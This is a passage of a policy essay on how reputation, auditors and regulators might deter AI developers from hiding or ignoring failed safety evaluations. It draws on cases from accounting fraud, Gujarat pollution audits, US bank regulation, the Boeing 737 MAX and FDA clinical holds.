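*The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) covers 585 companies that US authorities pursued for false financial accounts between 1978 and 2002. The companies' reputational losses, meaning lower future sales and higher costs of doing business, were more than 7.5 times their combined legal penalties. For each dollar by which a company had inflated its value, it lost that dollar when the truth came out, plus $0.36 in legal penalties and $2.71 in reputation. The paper calculates the reputational loss by subtraction, so it may include other things that lowered the share price.

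If hiding a failed evaluation had inflated Anthropic's value by 1%, the same ratio would imply a reputational loss of about $41 billion. Even with a one-in-three chance of discovery, the expected loss would be far above the $554 million gain. This is a very rough extrapolation from accounting fraud to a much larger company, but it suggests that investors may deter concealment better than the AI statutes do.

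Reputational penalties may do much less to deter a developer that admits the failure and goes ahead than one that hides it. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, examined listed companies that broke environmental laws between 1980 and 2000. They lost market value, but by about as much as their legal penalties, so there was little sign of a separate reputational loss. A likely reason is that pollution mostly hurts people who do not buy from the polluter, whereas fraud hurts investors who must decide whether to trust the company again. A model that helps a stranger make a weapon is more like pollution, but customers have their own reasons to avoid an agent that might break into their systems.

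Losing even one big customer could cancel the $554 million gain. Anthropic's five largest customers provided about 21% of its third-quarter revenue, by Sacra's figures. If one of average size among those five left for five months, the lost profit would roughly equal the gain, again assuming 50 cents of profit for each dollar of revenue. Many of Anthropic's largest customers have no long-term contract, so they could leave quickly. But they might stay if the model that failed was the best available.

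Governments can stop buying too. US agencies can bar an irresponsible contractor from new federal contracts, usually for up to three years. This might seriously threaten a developer that relied on government work, but Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in a quarter while it was fighting the Pentagon's supply-chain designation in court. Agencies may also hesitate to cut themselves off from a leading model.

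Staff could do more damage than any single customer by threatening to leave over an unsafe release. But employees who own shares gain from a successful release, so they may be less willing to make that threat. When OpenAI's employees threatened to leave in 2023, they did so to bring back their chief executive.

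## Whether auditors and regulators act on failed tests in other industries

Fines and orders to stop deter a developer only if somebody is willing to use them. In the condition d × e × L ≥ G, e is the chance that an authority acts once it knows of a failure. There are almost no AI cases from which to estimate e. The European Commission, for example, has yet to use its power to have a model withdrawn. Tests of factories, banks, aircraft and medicines have had consequences for much longer, so those industries provide more cases.

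### Auditors who depend on the company

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its most polluting factories to have yearly environmental audits. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure the pollution and report to the state regulator. The regulator could disqualify an auditor who filed false reports, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. But plants often paid less for an audit than the measurements cost, so some auditors presumably made them up.

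Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly chose about half of them for a two-year experiment with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements.
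- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the engineers' earned up to 50% more than those whose readings didn't.

The remaining plants kept the old system, and the engineers also checked some of them near the end of the second year. Auditors there had reported that 93% of readings for fine particles from boilers, an air pollutant, were within the legal limit, but 59% of the engineers' readings were over it. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings wrongly showed a plant to be within the limit. The new system cut these false readings by about 80%. Several audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest firms.

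About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted modestly less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Nearly all of the difference came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

Duflo and colleagues think the regulator's penalties explain this. The regulator could close a plant or cut off its electricity, but mostly did so in extreme cases. These measures made up less than 10% of its responses when pollution was below 1.5 times the limit, and more than 70% when it was above ten times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit was therefore unlikely to be closed or lose its electricity, even if its auditor reported honestly.

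An AI regulator that behaved the same way would be a weak deterrent in close cases. In the earlier example, a developer gains $1 billion by going ahead, and outsiders learn of half of all failures. If the authority acts on 70% of the failures it knows about, a penalty of about $2.9 billion is enough to deter the developer. If it acts on only 10% because the model is barely over the threshold, the penalty has to be $20 billion.

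The experiment also suggests that d and e affect each other, because officials are more likely to act on a report they trust. Before the experiment began, Gujarat's regulator thought the audits were so unreliable that it hardly used them. Industry went to court to have the audits abolished, arguing that the regulator did not follow up on them.

Plants were assigned to the new system at random, so this is much stronger evidence than a comparison between countries or industries. But Duflo and colleagues could not separate the effects of the four changes. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. They warn that the checkers might start colluding with the auditors over a longer period.

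The White House Accord, under which six AI companies are hiring their own auditors, resembles Gujarat's old system. Paying auditors from a common fund instead would be easy. If each company contributed $50 million a year, Anthropic would earn its share in about six and a half hours at its recent rate. Repeat checks would also be practical, since a second evaluator could rerun a fifth of the tests on a saved copy of the same model. If an auditor falsified five results, the second evaluator would have a 67% chance of checking at least one of them. Assigning auditors at random would be harder, because only a handful of organisations can test for certain dangers.

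Evidence from credit ratings suggests that the problem is not peculiar to Gujarat. Duflo and colleagues describe a study by Strobl and Xia, who compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the rated companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. The agencies may also have used different methods, but that alone would not easily explain this pattern. Duflo and colleagues also cite Griffin and Tang, who found that, within a single agency, the team that monitored existing ratings of complex debt was more accurate than the team that dealt with clients. An AI evaluator with only a few clients has at least as much reason to be lenient as these agencies.

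### Banks and the automatic trigger

In the 1980s, American regulators knew that hundreds of savings and loan associations, which took deposits and made home loans, were insolvent, but they let many stay open. The deposit insurance fund did not have enough money to close them all, and officials could hope that property prices would recover. Meanwhile, the owners of insolvent lenders had nothing left to lose, so some made even riskier loans.

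In 1987 five senators added to the pressure by meeting regulators about Lincoln Savings, whose owner had raised money for their campaigns and causes. Lincoln stayed open for two more years and then failed at a cost of roughly $3 billion. The savings and loan crisis as a whole cost taxpayers about $124 billion.

In 1991 Congress took away much of the regulators' discretion by creating a system called prompt corrective action, under which they must take certain steps when a bank's capital falls too low. The aim is to deal with the shortage early and minimise losses to the insurance fund, according to CLMR's *Government Accountability Office Reports On Prompt Corrective Action Framework*. Capital is roughly what would be left for the owners if the bank sold everything and paid its debts. The law measures it in several ways, and the table gives the simplest.

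| Capital as a share of assets | What the law requires |
|---|---|
| 5% or more | No special steps |
| At least 4% but below 5% | The bank needs permission to take deposits through brokers |
| Below 4% | The bank must stop paying dividends, limit its growth and submit a plan to rebuild its capital, usually within 45 days |
| Below 3% | The regulator must also take at least one harsher step, such as making the bank sell shares or replace its managers |
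| 2% or less | The regulator must put the bank into receivership or a similar process within 90 days, unless it and the deposit insurer agree on a better course |

A bank with 2% capital is still solvent on paper, so closing it at that point should cost the insurance fund little. The law also holds regulators accountable for delay by requiring an inspector general to investigate how they supervised any bank whose failure causes a large loss, and to publish the findings.

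The 2008 financial crisis severely tested this system. Almost 500 banks failed between 2008 and 2013, costing the fund about $73 billion. In 2011 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that every bank that had gone through prompt corrective action and then failed had caused the fund a loss. Relative to the banks' size, these losses were about as large as those from failed banks that had not gone through it.

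A separate review by three inspectors general found that regulators closed banks promptly once capital reached the lowest category. But that trigger came late, because a bank's reported capital falls only when the bank admits that its loans have gone bad, which can be years after making the loans. The Government Accountability Office recommended that regulators consider earlier triggers based on risky practices, such as lending too much to one industry.

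A fixed trigger can also tempt people to adjust the number that sets it off. In May 2008 the parent company of IndyMac, a large Californian lender, gave it $18 million. IndyMac's regulator let it count the money as if it had arrived by the end of March, which kept the bank in the top capital category. IndyMac failed in July and cost the deposit insurance fund more than $10 billion. Other banks fail before their capital falls to the trigger. Silicon Valley Bank still counted as well capitalised in March 2023, when customers withdrew $42 billion in a day, and regulators closed it the next morning.

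For AI, a useful trigger would have to be a measure that worsens before anyone is hurt. One candidate is the share of dangerous requests that outside testers can get past a model's filters. Hypothetically, a developer might have to produce a repair plan if testers succeeded 2% of the time, stop accepting new customers at 10%, and withdraw the model at 30%. Officials would need little courage to apply such a rule. But the developer would have a strong reason to train its filters on the test itself, so the testers would need to keep changing their requests.

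### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new aircraft before American airlines can fly it. But the FAA does not have enough staff to check everything, so it lets some of a manufacturer's employees do part of the work on its behalf. For the 737 MAX, it gave Boeing 28 of 87 certification tasks in 2013. By November 2016, four months before the FAA approved the aircraft, Boeing had 79 of 91 tasks.

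After two crashes killed 346 people, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure spent 18 months investigating and published *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Staff of the committee's Democratic majority wrote the report, and some of its language is harsh, but it relies heavily on Boeing's and the FAA's own records. In one of these, an internal Boeing survey from November 2016, 39% of the employees who acted for the FAA said they had experienced "undue pressure".

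Both crashes involved new software that relied on a single sensor and could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing had a warning in 2012, when one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond after the software activated wrongly in a simulator, and described the result as catastrophic. Under FAA guidance, pilots are expected to react to this type of fault within four seconds.

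Boeing noted the result in at least six internal documents but told the committee it could find no record of sharing it with the FAA. The committee also found several cases in which Boeing employees acting for the FAA had not passed on important safety information, because no rule required them to. An AI developer's staff could be in the same position after a failed evaluation.

The FAA learned much more after the first crash, yet it took months to act.

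| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 29 October 2018 | A Lion Air 737 MAX crashes in Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board |
| 11 December 2018 | An FAA board reviews an estimate that, without a repair, the fleet could have more than 15 fatal crashes over 30 years |
| 10 March 2019 | An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashes, killing all 157 people on board |
| 11 March 2019 | The FAA tells other countries that the aircraft may keep flying |
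| 12 March 2019 | By this date, authorities in China, Australia, Britain, France, Germany and five other countries have grounded it |
| 13 March 2019 | The FAA grounds it |

The December estimate implied one fatal crash every two years, assuming that 99 out of 100 pilots would respond correctly to the fault. The FAA could have grounded the aircraft that day, but it let airlines keep flying it while Boeing changed the software. The second crash came 89 days later. Here d was high, because the regulator had a written estimate of the danger, but e was low until the second crash.

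The FAA did not obviously break its own rules by waiting. HSToday reports that a later review by the Department of Transportation's inspector general found some shortcomings, but also found that the FAA's steps after the crashes were in line with its process for assessing risk. A review of the software that the FAA drafted in February 2019 found no breach by Boeing. Regulators and companies can both follow their procedures while a dangerous product stays in use, which is a good reason to doubt that an AI model is safe just because its developer complies with a safety framework.

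After the second MAX crash, the FAA wanted data linking it to the first, while other authorities thought two similar crashes in five months were enough to ground the plane. The foreign authorities also had less to lose by grounding it. None of them had originally certified the MAX, Boeing's main factories were not in their countries, and some European governments had a stake in Boeing's rival Airbus. The FAA was much closer to Boeing. The agency's head of safety had left in 2013 to work for a trade group that represented Boeing, and returned in 2017, after the FAA had certified the aircraft. In a later survey of the FAA's certification staff, 56% thought outside influence on the agency was affecting safety.

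The foreign authorities deserve only limited credit. They had accepted the FAA's approval of the MAX, and none grounded the fleet after the first crash. Their independence probably brought the American grounding forward by days rather than months. But once the FAA acted, it kept the MAX grounded for 20 months, at enormous cost to Boeing.

Congress changed the certification system in December 2020. Manufacturers now have to give the FAA important safety information, the FAA must approve each manufacturer employee who acts on its behalf, and managers can be fined for interfering with those employees' work. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. Nobody died, but the FAA grounded 171 similar aircraft the next day and later limited Boeing's production. It responded far faster than it had after the 2018 crash. The new law may have contributed, but so may the memory of the earlier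 crashes. Even with the law in place, inspectors had not noticed that the panel's bolts were missing.

### Stopping a drug trial before anyone is hurt

Before a company can test a new drug on people in the United States, it must send its plans and the results of its laboratory and animal tests to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The trial can start 30 days later unless the FDA issues a clinical hold, an order that can also stop a trial already under way.

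The FDA can put a clinical trial on hold without showing that the drug has hurt anybody. It can do so because the risk to patients is unreasonable, or because the company has not provided enough information to judge the risk. The second ground would suit ambiguous AI evaluations, because the developer would have to wait until it had better evidence.

The biotechnology company Geron was preparing the first human trial of a treatment made from embryonic stem cells, for people with spinal cord injuries. An animal study found small cysts in some of the treated animals, and in 2009 the FDA put the trial on hold before any patient had received the treatment. The hold was much like a halt after a failed AI safety evaluation. Geron did further animal tests, and the FDA lifted the hold after about 11 months.

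Holds are fairly common. Two FDA officials, Lapteva and Pariser, studied a year of applications to the agency's drug centre and found that it had put about 9% of them on hold. There is no good figure for how long holds usually last. The FDA treats applications as confidential, so most public examples come from companies that chose or needed to tell their investors. Confidentiality probably makes holds easier to impose, because officials don't have to accuse a company in public, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether officials use the power well.

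Holds are also easier to impose because they come early. A drug in early trials has no customers and may be years from sale, so few people complain when the FDA stops it. In the deterrence condition, G is still small. Withdrawing an AI model that millions of people use at work is a much harder decision for an official than stopping it during testing.

Holds can also harm patients, some of whom may die because a good drug arrived late. The rules limit this a little by requiring the agency to explain a hold in writing within 30 days, and to answer within 30 days once the company has responded to all of the agency's concerns. An AI authority would need similar deadlines, probably shorter ones.

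### What went with action, and what with delay

Only the Gujarat experiment gives strong evidence of cause and effect. The other cases differ in too many ways for any single feature to explain them. Still, the FDA and the FAA are worth comparing, because both require approval before a product reaches the public and both often have to decide with incomplete evidence. A company has to wait when the FDA lacks information about its trial, but the MAX kept flying while the FAA lacked information about it. This was partly because the aircraft was already in service, but the FAA had also let Boeing do most of the checking before approval.

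Requiring approval is therefore not enough by itself. If an AI developer's own staff did most of the tests on behalf of a licensing authority, the authority might know little more than it does now. The 2020 aircraft reforms suggest a partial remedy, which is to let the authority choose the staff who act for it and punish managers who pressure them.

Fixed triggers worked well at getting reluctant officials to act. Bank regulators kept insolvent lenders open for years in the 1980s, but after 2008 they closed failing banks promptly under a law that required it. However, a trigger depends on the measure it uses, and capital was slow to reflect banks' problems. Discretion might have worked better for banks like Silicon Valley Bank, where supervisors could see problems before the capital ratio fell. A law can combine the two approaches by setting a point at which officials must act and still allowing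 them to act sooner.

Having several authorities helped when one was too close to the company it regulated, but not before the first 737 MAX crash, because the other authorities had relied on the FAA's work. For AI, European officials would add little by simply accepting an American evaluator's report and much more by running their own tests, as the EU's AI Act allows.

Officials were most likely to delay when they could see the harm from acting but could only estimate the harm from waiting. Closing a savings and loan association would have used up scarce insurance money immediately, while keeping it open only made a larger loss more likely. The FAA knew that acting would force airlines to stop using hundreds of aircraft, but it had only a forecast of the harm from waiting. A developer's failed evaluation would present the same choice between certain lost sales and a possible catastrophe.

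### Where AI differs

Bank supervisors have an agreed way to measure capital, though the result can mislead them, and pollution inspectors can compare a reading with a legal limit. No test of an AI model is as settled as that capital measure or legal limit. Two competent evaluators can get different results from the same model because they tried different ways of getting past its filters. This makes it difficult to write a rule that automatically triggers a halt for most dangers, and a developer can easily dispute a halt that is ordered.

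The small number of AI developers also matters. The United States has more than 4,000 insured banks, so another bank can usually take over a failed one's customers within days. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and more than 30 audit firms. AI has only a few leading developers, so halting one would affect a large share of the market, and officials might think the company too important to stop. But a regulator with six companies to watch can know each of them far better than an inspector with thousands of factories can.

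Speed is a more serious difficulty. Gujarat's auditors made three visits a year, a bank has about 45 days to write its plan, and the FDA has 30 days to review a proposed trial. A model can come out about three weeks after outside testers first see it, so any of these timetables would be too slow unless the developer had to wait for the result. But a developer can switch off a model that runs on its own computers within minutes, whereas an airline has to find other aircraft and a bank has to repay its depositors. An AI authority could therefore order short halts more readily than the FAA or a bank regulator can.

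Rivalry between countries could be a bigger obstacle to ordering a halt than any of these practical problems. The American government grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months even though this helped Airbus, so officials do sometimes put safety above a national champion. But 346 people had died before it was grounded. Many American officials also think a lead in AI could decide a war, which few people thought about a lead in passenger aircraft. They would be under heavy pressure to let a developer carry on, especially if the only evidence was a failed test.

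Foreign authorities might then act first, as they did with the 737 MAX. Their decisions kept the plane out of much of the world, and the United States followed within days. An EU order against an American model would have less force, because the developer could keep selling it at home and using it in its own research. But the Commission would have to explain its reasons to the developer, and if it published them, American officials would find it much harder to say they had not known.
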